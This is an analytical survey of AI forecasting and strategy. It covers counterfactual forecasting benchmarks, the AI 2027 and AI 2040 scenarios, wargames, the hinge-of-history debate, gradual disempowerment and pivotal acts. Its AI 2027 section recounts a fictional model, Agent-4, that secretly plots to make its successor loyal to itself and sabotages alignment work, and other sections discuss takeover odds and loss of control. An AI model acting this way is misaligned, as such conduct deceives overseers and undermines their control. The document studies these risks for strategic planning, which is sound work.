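The methods so far ask what would happen if some future event occurred. People also ask "what if" questions about the past, but until recently hardly anyone had measured how well they answer them. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a programme to measure this. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, pointed out that organisations draw lessons from their failures by deciding what would have worked instead, but there is little evidence that those lessons are usually right.

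Nobody can rerun real history, so hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations instead, according to IARPA. In one part of the programme, teams of three spent 12 hours over six days analysing simulated games and answering "what if" questions about them. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) compared ways to combine the team members' answers. Including each person's earlier forecasts alongside the final one helped the most. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what really happened in the games made the results slightly worse. The differences were small, but the second result is a reason to doubt that skill at ordinary prediction carries over to counterfactuals.

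Researchers now run similar tests on AI. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), AI models read a report on a strategy game at turn 60 and predict what happens later. The researchers can also change the saved game, such as by giving one civilisation 500 gold, and play it forward again. An expanded version in November (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*) replays each saved game 1,000 times with different random events, so the researchers can compare a forecast with how often the predicted event happens.

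In the November tests, 24 models made a forecast, received one true fact about the game's future, and forecast again. When the fact made a real difference, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they changed them by the wrong amount so often that, on average across all questions, the second forecasts were no better than the first.

The models did better when the researchers made a deliberate change. In a simulated epidemic, they vaccinated part of the population on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without the vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations. The researchers mostly ran the models on their lowest reasoning settings, so the models could probably do better.

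### How accurate forecasters are in 2026

AI models have improved quickly at predicting real events. In October 2025, superforecasters were modestly ahead of the best model, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several models had probably matched them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Metaculus runs a separate contest between bots and a team of professional forecasters. The professionals led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, but were barely ahead in Metaculus' results for January to May 2026.

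Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new models with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, points out that some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a betting market, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had demonstrably beaten that price. The closest were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median. On those questions, matching superforecasters may mean little more than doing about as well as someone who copies the market price.

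Short-term accuracy hasn't shown whether worried experts or sceptical superforecasters are better guides to AI risk. In 2022, 169 people from both groups made forecasts about threats to humanity. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

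Even a clear winner on such questions might not be the better guide to 2100. A typical question in the Metaculus contest is how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Forecasters can look up past deliveries and soon learn whether they were right, but they can do neither for human extinction. In the June version of *ForecastBench-Sim*, the average error on numerical questions was nearly five times as large for forecasts 210 turns ahead as for forecasts 30 turns ahead.

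Forecasts of rare events are especially hard to score. If a certain kind of disaster has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, there is a 90 percent chance of a century without one. At 1 percent a year, the chance is still 37 percent. So a hundred years of results might not show which of two forecasters is more accurate, even if their estimates differ tenfold. In a simulated city where rare events had an average probability of 1.5 percent, every AI model tested overestimated their probability, with average forecasts between 5 and 30 percent.

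Another problem with conditional forecasts is that only the forecast for the branch that happens can be scored. If an indicator has a 20 percent chance of occurring, the forecast for the world where it occurs can't be scored 80 percent of the time.

These weaknesses limit what AI can add to conditional trees. A model could score thousands of candidate questions in the time eight people took to score 13. But a question's score depends on how far its answer would move the forecast, and the models in the strategy game got this wrong. In the variance formula, doubling the gap between the two conditional forecasts quadruples the score.

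People may not know what will change their minds. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the institute's superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk of extinction, one from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and the other from 1 to 4.2 percent. The cause may have been recent events or the exercise of imagining combinations of indicators. As questions resolve in 2030, the researchers plan to check whether participants change their forecasts in the way they expected to. Forecasters also can't use a tree to score an event that nobody thought to include, which is one reason strategists also use scenario exercises.

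## Scenarios and wargames with alternative branches

Someone who writes a possible future as a story has to say what happens between the events forecasters usually ask about, and may notice an event the forecasters missed. The writer may also find a decision that would change the course of the story, and can then write a branch for each choice.

The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), from the AI Futures Project, which is run by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. US Vice President J. D. Vance has read the scenario, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026.

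### Where the story splits

The team wrote *AI 2027* by starting in the present and repeatedly asking "what would happen next". When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends for 2025 and 2026. After that, AI in the story greatly speeds up its own development, and the team considers its guesses about this later period much less certain.

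In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates more and more of its research. By September 2027 its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and is secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when another AI system adds random noise to them, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the press.

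The government and OpenBrain set up a joint committee, and the safety researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. If OpenBrain races on, superintelligent AI (AI much better than the best humans at every mental task) eventually wipes out humanity. If it slows down, people stay in control, but very few of them hold power.

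The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then asked what would most likely have kept humans in control given the same events up to October 2027. The date makes sense within the story because the committee has evidence that nobody had in August and can still switch Agent-4 off, which may no longer be possible once Agent-4 has designed its successor. Slowing down also has a clear downside, the loss of some or all of a two-month lead.

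But the story could have split elsewhere. In mid-2026, Chinese leaders debate whether to steal OpenBrain's current model or wait for a better one, since they may get only one chance. In February 2027 the president decides against nationalising OpenBrain, and in August American diplomats ignore Chinese approaches about arms control. Any of these choices might have changed the ending as much as the committee's. The team also explored many other branches, so the published one is plausibly decisive, but nobody has shown that it is the most important.

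### How the dated claims turned out

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with the first nine months of real events. The table adds claims for 2026, using estimates from Epoch AI, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan and The Wall Street Journal.

| Date in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | The best score was 74.5% |
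| June 2025 | The leading company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI was worth this by October |
| Late 2025 | The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Late 2025 | The leader is 3–9 months ahead of other companies | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |
| Late 2025 | The leader's newest public model took 10²⁷ operations to train | Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ |
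| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese models are about six months behind | They had trailed by about seven months on average since 2023 |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI research into one national effort | In September, American agencies named six separate Chinese companies |
| End of 2026 | The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | OpenAI's was about $50 billion in late November |

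The team estimated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65 percent of the story's pace. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 percent, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the team considers less important. Most of the descriptive claims, such as the rise of coding agents, were on schedule. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a wider survey in which forecasters made the same mistakes, overestimating SWE-bench scores and underestimating revenue.

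A scenario with dates can be rescaled when events run behind it. This one had rapid acceleration starting at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the acceleration starts in late 2027 and superintelligence arrives in mid-2029 instead of December 2027. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

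The most important claim for 2026 is harder to check. By the end of that year in the story, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast. Better software supplies about half of all AI progress there, so overall progress is about 1.45 times as fast (0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5). METR's October figures for Anthropic are that progress is 1.9 times as fast and that AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which would put Anthropic ahead of the story. The figure for all developers together is 1.4, which gives about 1.3 by the same calculation, slightly behind the story.

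Kokotajlo's own forecast has moved later and then earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author, says that his median for the rapid acceleration had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, though he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. In early 2026 his median for full automation of coding was 2029. By July he expected AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2028.

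This is a good record for such a specific story, but most of the successes are continued trends. The branch depends instead on one company being so far ahead that one committee can decide for everyone, and by late 2025 the American companies were nearly level. In the story, the public also learns of the danger from a leak in October 2027, but company heads were already calling for a slowdown by September 2026.

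### Five plans to choose from

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The main fork comes in 2029, and readers of the web version can select any of five plans, as Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?*. Eli Lifland, one of the team, estimated how each would turn out, splitting Plan C into two versions, and five of the six authors gave odds that each would happen:

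| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China and makes nearly all AI research public | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
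| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Halts frontier progress for at least a few years | No estimate | Not listed separately |

Plans A and C start similarly, with the president talking to China, but end differently. In Plan C, China insists on checking American compliance, the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and the deal fails. In Plan A, both countries declare their large chip purchases, admit inspectors, and pause all new training while they install devices that can detect it. The smallest change that turns Plan C into Plan A is therefore a concession on inspection, an issue that also divided the United States and the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan.

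Plan A also has to account for the agreement failing. If it failed after years, both sides would have far more chips to race with. So the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, where each side can destroy or seize the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory.

Lifland's estimates put the chance of an AI takeover 47 percentage points lower under Plan A than under Plan D, so moving one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the overall chance by 0.47 points. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. The gap could also be misleading in the same way as a conditional market, because governments able to agree on Plan A would probably handle other dangers well too. Some of the 47 points may therefore reflect the kind of world in which Plan A happens rather than the effect of the plan itself.

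The estimates also vary between sources. 80,000 Hours puts the odds of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

One plan can also lead to another. Within three weeks of publication, Kokotajlo had come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Something like Plan C+ would then be the first step towards Plan A. The negotiations that Lifland called for in December would aim at Plan A or S, with Plan B as the fallback. The apparent single fork in 2029 could therefore be several decisions spread over years.

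### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

A game that many groups play gives some evidence about whether different people, starting from the same place, would make the same choices, which a single story can't show. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

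Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides which AI research to pursue. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator works out the results, often with dice. The teams are racing towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a final roll determines whether that AI is safe.

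The bad endings tended to follow a similar course. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously while putting most of their own research into more capable systems. Someone stole model weights or research secrets, often without the victim knowing. As one side neared the goal, the other attacked to stop it, having no assurance that it would stay independent afterwards. Rivals sometimes made a last-minute deal, but at least one of them usually broke it.

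In the better endings, governments recognised the problem early, spent years building trust, and agreed on a treaty with strong checks. Pausing development before the final stage also helped. In almost every game at least one team championed safety, but this did not ensure a good result.

No team ever delayed its final system because of safety worries, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. If 40 teams had this choice and each had a 7 percent chance of delaying, the chance of seeing at least one delay would be 95 percent, so the real rate among players like these is probably below 7 percent. The time to slow down seems to have been several turns earlier, before anyone was about to win. *AI 2027* puts its branch late, when OpenBrain already has a superhuman researcher, so the games are a reason to look for an earlier branch.

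Repeated play can also separate dramatic events from influential ones. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. The invasion set Western companies back and made the world less stable, but it usually slowed AI without stopping it or deciding who won. In a single story, it would probably have looked like the turning point.

These patterns are partly impressions, because facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also don't report how many games ended well or badly. A stronger test would give half the groups a hotline between Washington and Beijing, leave everything else the same, and compare the endings. Wargame designers already run comparisons like this, but Intelligence Rising was designed mainly for teaching.

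### Nearcasting and backcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky proposed *nearcasting*, or answering strategic questions as if transformative AI were about to arrive in a world much like today's. He wanted to get around a common problem, that an action can help under one set of assumptions about the future and do harm under another. Nearcasting lets people ask what a particular company should do with its current security and staff, under current laws, which directs attention to decisions that people today could soon face. But as Stein-Perlman (2023) points out in *Framing AI strategy*, a way of framing strategy also leads people to ignore some things. Nearcasting leaves out institutions that don't exist yet, and its answers become outdated if the technology takes decades.

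*Backcasting* starts from a desired future and works backwards to what has to happen first. The energy researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982. Suppose the goal is for the United States and China to be checking each other's data centres by the end of 2029, and that engineers need 18 months to develop and test the equipment and a year to install it. They would have to start by the middle of 2027, though the decision to start would attract little attention at the time. Kokotajlo uses similar reasoning when he urges companies to start building verification devices now. Backcasting can show which steps are urgent, but it can't predict whether anyone will take them.

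### Three objections

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, for the same reason that unpacking raised experts' estimates of how the missile crisis might have ended. Each added detail makes the story less probable, as with Ferguson's chain of events after 1914. Readers do make this mistake. In November 2025 the *AI 2027* team added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Karnofsky was more careful with his stories of AI catastrophe on Cold Takes, telling readers that they were meant more to help visualise possibilities than to provide arguments.

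The AI Futures Project replies that detail also exposes weak plans. It thinks most policy proposals look worse once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed, a test it calls "scenario scrutiny". A vague forecast would also have been harder to grade. These are fair reasons to use a story to find problems, but not to treat its ending as a forecast.

The games are also artificial because players know they are in a crisis, whereas Google's managers in 2019 had no facilitator to tell them they faced a decisive choice. Even so, some players overlooked the crisis, and government teams often worked on misinformation while companies were close to the final technology. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and all five conference games were held at effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI risk is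 common. One might expect such players to be unusually cautious, which makes it more striking that none of them delayed. But they were playing a game with victory conditions and a last turn, and nobody would really die if they lost.

The most serious objection is that designers build in the outcome they later report as a finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and then observed that governments nearly always fell behind. They also left out other actors after early trials suggested that these had little effect, so the game can't show a smaller country making the decisive move. Three of the four researchers wrote the rules, ran the games and reported the results.

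The game's designers answer in part that they don't control everything that happens, because players can try almost anything. Their own views also changed. After years of running the game, they were more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected other countries' independence.

Other designs would be a better check. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, sets out five scenarios based on whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or several control the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two paths, which gives ten endings. In some of them progress levels off, a possibility that a story about an accelerating race leaves out. The set is not fully independent, because CFG consulted existing projects, including *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and the most useful entries would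 come from people who expect no such branch.

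## Whether the decisive time is now, later or spread out

A story with a decisive branch has to date it, usually within a few years of the writing. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a broader claim in 1984, when he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". If he was right, people who care about the distant future have reason to spend their money and effort soon, but they might do better to save if a more important time is still to come.

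Parfit mostly asserted this without argument. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, made the claim precise enough to examine. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by directly spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it. This measure depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential in this sense even if they said nothing.

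MacAskill's measure of influence is close to leverage, but it also depends on what the actor could know. A hunter-gatherer who might have been able to redirect the whole human future with some small act would not count as influential if they had no way of knowing this.

### The argument from a low prior

A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the particular evidence for it. MacAskill sets his by treating himself as someone picked at random from everyone who will ever live. By the same reasoning, a person picked at random in Scotland has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there.

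He tests the claim that we are among the million most influential people ever, in a civilisation that goes on to settle other stars. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of this is 10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴, or one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, it is one in 100 million.

Evidence can raise a low prior. Its strength is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance gives a factor of about 3, and statisticians call 100 "decisive". The case for an imminent hinge rests on informal arguments about technologies that don't exist yet, so MacAskill doubts that it is anywhere near strong enough.

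He also finds the claim "fishy". Anyone who concludes that they live at the most important time ever should suspect their reasoning, just as they would suspect the shuffle if a pack of cards came out in perfect order. People have reached this conclusion before. In the third century BC, the adviser Li Si told the king of Qin that his chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin unified China in 221 BC, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

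MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year, and it can't keep growing this fast, because even 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would mean 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. While fast growth lasts, people make more inventions per decade and are more likely to reach a critical one. He considers this the best argument that we live at a decisive time, but it applies as much to the next few centuries as to this one. In an earlier version of the argument, the 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, and called those figures very unstable.

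His other argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, had no idea how long humanity might last, and held moral views most people now reject. MacAskill thinks such a person would have done better to leave their money to us than to spend it then on trying to improve the distant future. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war could cause a global winter. If knowledge keeps growing, people in 2200 will probably find us similarly ignorant, and we should leave our money to them.

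### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill tested a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes the statement that humanity will fill the galaxy. If we knew that, preventing extinction would not be urgent, whereas Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it.

If the claim is only that the future population is enormous on average, the prior is the average of 1/N, where N is the size of the future. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. For example, if history is equally likely to have ten centuries left or a million, the prior for this century is 0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/1,000,000, or about 5 percent. Dividing 1 by the average, which is about 500,000 centuries, would give a prior of only one in 500,000.

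Mogensen supposes a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last who will ever live. On that assumption, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is at least 0.1 × 1 million ÷ 7.7 billion, or one in 77,000. This is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure, but raising it to 10 percent would still take evidence with a Bayes factor of roughly 8,600.

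MacAskill had added a note to his post in 2020 that partly answers this. He wrote that the discussion could focus on the joint claim that this century is the most influential and that a vast future follows, since people who believe we live at the hinge of history think both are likely if we act wisely. The joint claim does have a tiny prior probability. But this century could still be decisive even if the joint claim is unlikely, because a century that ended human history would be decisive too.

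Mogensen also thinks the definition is unclear about whose beliefs matter. MacAskill says to use our own beliefs to work out how much good someone in 1600 could have done, yet he also treats that person's ignorance as limiting the good they could have done. One fix is to imagine that the person had tried to do as much good as possible based on their own beliefs, and then use our beliefs to judge how good the result would have been.

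The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. He can't define investment as anything meant to do good in the distant future, because then people who care most about that future would only ever invest.

Even with a clear definition, the growth of influence wouldn't show that saving is better. If a unit of money did 1 unit of good in 1600 whether its owner spent or saved it, and does 10 today either way, then spending has become ten times as influential, but saving is still no better than spending. The trend also implies that we are more influential than any of the 100 billion or so people before us, which would be improbable by MacAskill's first argument.

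### Ord's prior

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord mainly objected to giving every century the same prior probability of being the most influential. He argued that extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one, and the prior should therefore be lower for centuries further in the future.

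If nobody knows how likely such an event is in each century, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the probability that it happens in the next century at 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of centuries that have passed without it. Ord prefers a variant, 1/(2n + 2). Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule gives one in 2,002 and the variant gives one in 4,002. Ord then counts lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is more like a twentieth of human history. This raises the probability to 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with his variant.

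MacAskill answered that the result depends on when the count starts. Under Laplace's rule, starting three centuries ago gives a chance of one in five, while starting with the first mammals, about two million centuries ago, gives about one in two million. By the same rule, the first human would have had a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord replied that he would use the rule mainly for events that rule out later ones. He added that MacAskill's prior proves too much, since it implies, before anyone has looked at the evidence, that there is almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century.

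Ord and MacAskill were partly answering different questions, as MacAskill noted. Ord's prior concerns whether something irreversible will happen soon, and it seems the better prior for that question. MacAskill's concerns whether we are the people best placed to affect the future. An irreversible event could be likely this century even if nobody alive can do much about it.

### From centuries to single events

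The prior is much higher when the question is about one event and a nearer outcome. Suppose one of 50 candidate events will decide which company leads AI in 2030. Each has a prior of one in 50, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise that to 67 percent. The same evidence would raise a prior of one in 100 million to only about one in a million.

Also, only one century can be the "most influential", but an outcome can have several pivotal events or none, so counting the candidates is at best a starting point.

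The suspicion of fishiness does apply here. An executive who concludes that the decisive event is happening this year at their own company may be right, but they would tend to conclude this even if they were wrong, because they know their own company best. MacAskill's emphasis on knowledge applies too. Google's managers in 2019 look very influential in hindsight, but they couldn't have known how people would respond to a public chatbot, so on his measure they had less influence than they seem to have had.

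### Change without a decisive event

A century could also be decisive without containing any decisive event. The French historian Fernand Braudel gave the best-known version of this view in his 1949 history of the Mediterranean. He distinguished the very slow influence of geography and climate, the slow changes in economies and societies, and the quick succession of battles and treaties, which he compared to "crests of foam" on the tides. In 1571, for example, a Christian fleet destroyed most of the Ottoman navy at Lepanto, but the Ottomans rebuilt it within a year and kept Cyprus. Braudel wrote much of the book as a prisoner of war in Germany, and later said he had needed to believe that history happened at a deeper level than the news reaching the camp.

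*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could gradually lose control of their future. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. About 60 percent of US national output pays for labour, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and ministries will have reason to replace their staff, and those that don't will tend to lose to those that do. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens. Elections could continue but matter less over time.

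Efforts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can still pay their bills. But they then depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

A counterfactual test would show very little effect from any one step in a gradual loss of control. If human influence over an institution fell by 3 percent a year, half of it would be gone in 23 years, but it would never fall by more than 3 percentage points in a single year. A company that kept its human managers would change little if a rival then took its customers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of which are rational for the people who make them.

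There could still be a deadline. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of that threshold among their open questions. A dramatic event might also come at the end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a possible pathway in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The underlying cause would be the accumulated weakness.

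In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against the idea of decisive moments. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies gradually. American factories, for example, took about forty years to reorganise around electric power. New methods, the products that use them and the adoption of those products each move at their own pace. Adoption can lag decades behind a technology's capabilities where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. In a follow-up article, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. If they are right, the date of a training run matters much less than the many later decisions by hospitals, courts and employers.

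### Events that change the structures

Gradual scenarios may leave out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these accounts each loss of influence makes the next one easier and meets little resistance. In past technological upheavals, people who stood to lose often organised, sometimes violently. He therefore expects several branching points, at different times in the United States, China and Europe. He also thinks that expecting superintelligence could cause a social upheaval before the technology exists. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 fit this fairly well, since they were partly a response to what AI might soon do. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, so resistance may weaken when people need it most.

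The historical sociologist William Sewell accepted that structures shape most of what happens, but argued in the 1990s that a few events change those structures. His main example was the storming of the Bastille. The violence alarmed many deputies in the National Assembly at first, but they embraced it once the king had backed down. In doing so, they linked popular violence to legitimate government, which most deputies had kept separate, and gave later revolutionaries a model. A follower of Braudel could reply that the crown was nearly bankrupt and bread was expensive, so another riot might soon have had the same effect.

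An event in Sewell's sense changes what people think is possible or permitted, so people have to notice it. ChatGPT's release is a better candidate than the transformer paper because it quickly changed what Google's executives were willing to risk.

Automated AI research might also compress years of invention into months, leaving structures that change slowly little time to adjust. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for a hospital or regulator to approve them, so the usual lag in adoption may not slow AI research, though it could still slow everything else. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25 percent chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs and AI that actually does half of knowledge work, and a 50 percent chance that less than ten will. A contest over who controls the most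 powerful AI could therefore end before most offices have changed much.

### Too late before the crisis

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should plan around the point of no return, the day when those trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before AI controls anything.

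He gave three examples. In one, a company has a superhuman AI safely contained but doesn't know how to align it, and rivals are about to build and release their own. In another, weaker AI systems earn so much money that nobody can win the political fight to slow them down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has left the public and governments too divided to take a warning seriously. Daily life could look fairly normal in all three.

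A remedy also takes time, so the last chance to act comes even earlier, and how much earlier depends on who is acting. Suppose a disaster would happen at the end of 2032. If a law would take two years to pass and two more to put into effect, legislators would have to start work on it by the end of 2028. A company that could prevent the disaster by switching off a model might have until the week before.

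Kokotajlo conceded that influence might disappear over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. This weakens the idea of a single date. If people could reduce the risk by at most 40 percentage points one year, 30 the next, then 15, then 5, the point of no return would depend on the smallest reduction someone considered worth having. Kokotajlo's argument is still a good reason not to wait for a visible crisis.

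### One act or many

People who think the outcome is still open disagree about who could settle it. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as an act that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. This is much narrower than a pivotal event, which only has to matter for some stated later outcome.

Arbital's entry compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that doesn't. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 to 90 percent red would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal, and neither would one that slightly slowed the dealing. The entry lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis among the events that aren't pivotal.

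Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that survival requires someone to use a powerful, aligned AI to do one very large thing that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. He thinks people must align the first dangerously capable AI correctly on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone. He also expects five others to be able to build an equally deadly AI within two years of the first company being able to, so one careful company can't solve the problem by stopping or by building only a weak, safe system. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He offered it as a rough guide to how powerful the AI would have to be, and said he didn't advocate it.

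Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected that planning such an act is itself dangerous. A laboratory that intended to destroy everyone's chips would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also need staff willing to break property laws and cross borders. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed reaching the same kind of result through a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions each make part of the change. For example, companies could make the internet much more secure while various countries installed devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI.

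Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would control those devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen an alarming example to be frank about what was involved, and that Critch's example sounded milder only because it was vague. Another commenter pointed out that such a device might be a missile, so a false alarm could lead to one being fired into another country.

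These are strong objections to Critch's example, but they apply less well to the general idea. Suppose ten governments each have an independent 90 percent chance of joining an agreement. If all ten are necessary, the agreement has a 35 percent chance of success and any one of them can block it. If any seven are enough, the chance is 99 percent, and it is still 95 percent after one has refused. A process that can tolerate some refusals has no decisive participant, which makes it safer and makes it harder for a historian to say when the outcome was decided. But seven governments are not enough if a single holdout can build a catastrophic AI, as Yudkowsky fears.

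Past experience may not settle the matter. *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a defence of Yudkowsky's position, accepts that single heroic acts seldom resolve complicated situations but warns that a general rule doesn't help people recognise an exception. Yudkowsky's later proposal nevertheless depends on many institutions. According to Lawfare, he and Nate Soares call in their book for a suspension of all efforts to make machines think, which no company could bring about alone.

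### Spend, save or prepare

The case for saving is strongest over long periods. MacAskill calculates that money earning 5 percent a year above inflation grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, its owner's share of that economy grows about sevenfold over the same period. Over the five or ten years that many people in AI now have in mind, interest matters much less, and the main reason to wait is to learn which spending would help.

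Suppose a donor could wait ten years, earn 5 percent a year, and then choose projects that do 1.5 times as much good per unit of money as today's. The money would grow by a factor of 1.63, so each unit saved would do 1.63 × 1.5 = 2.44 times as much good as it would if spent today. But it would do no good if the point of no return had already passed.

| Yearly chance that the point of no return arrives | Chance that it has not arrived after ten years | Expected good from waiting (spending now = 1) |
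|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.3 |

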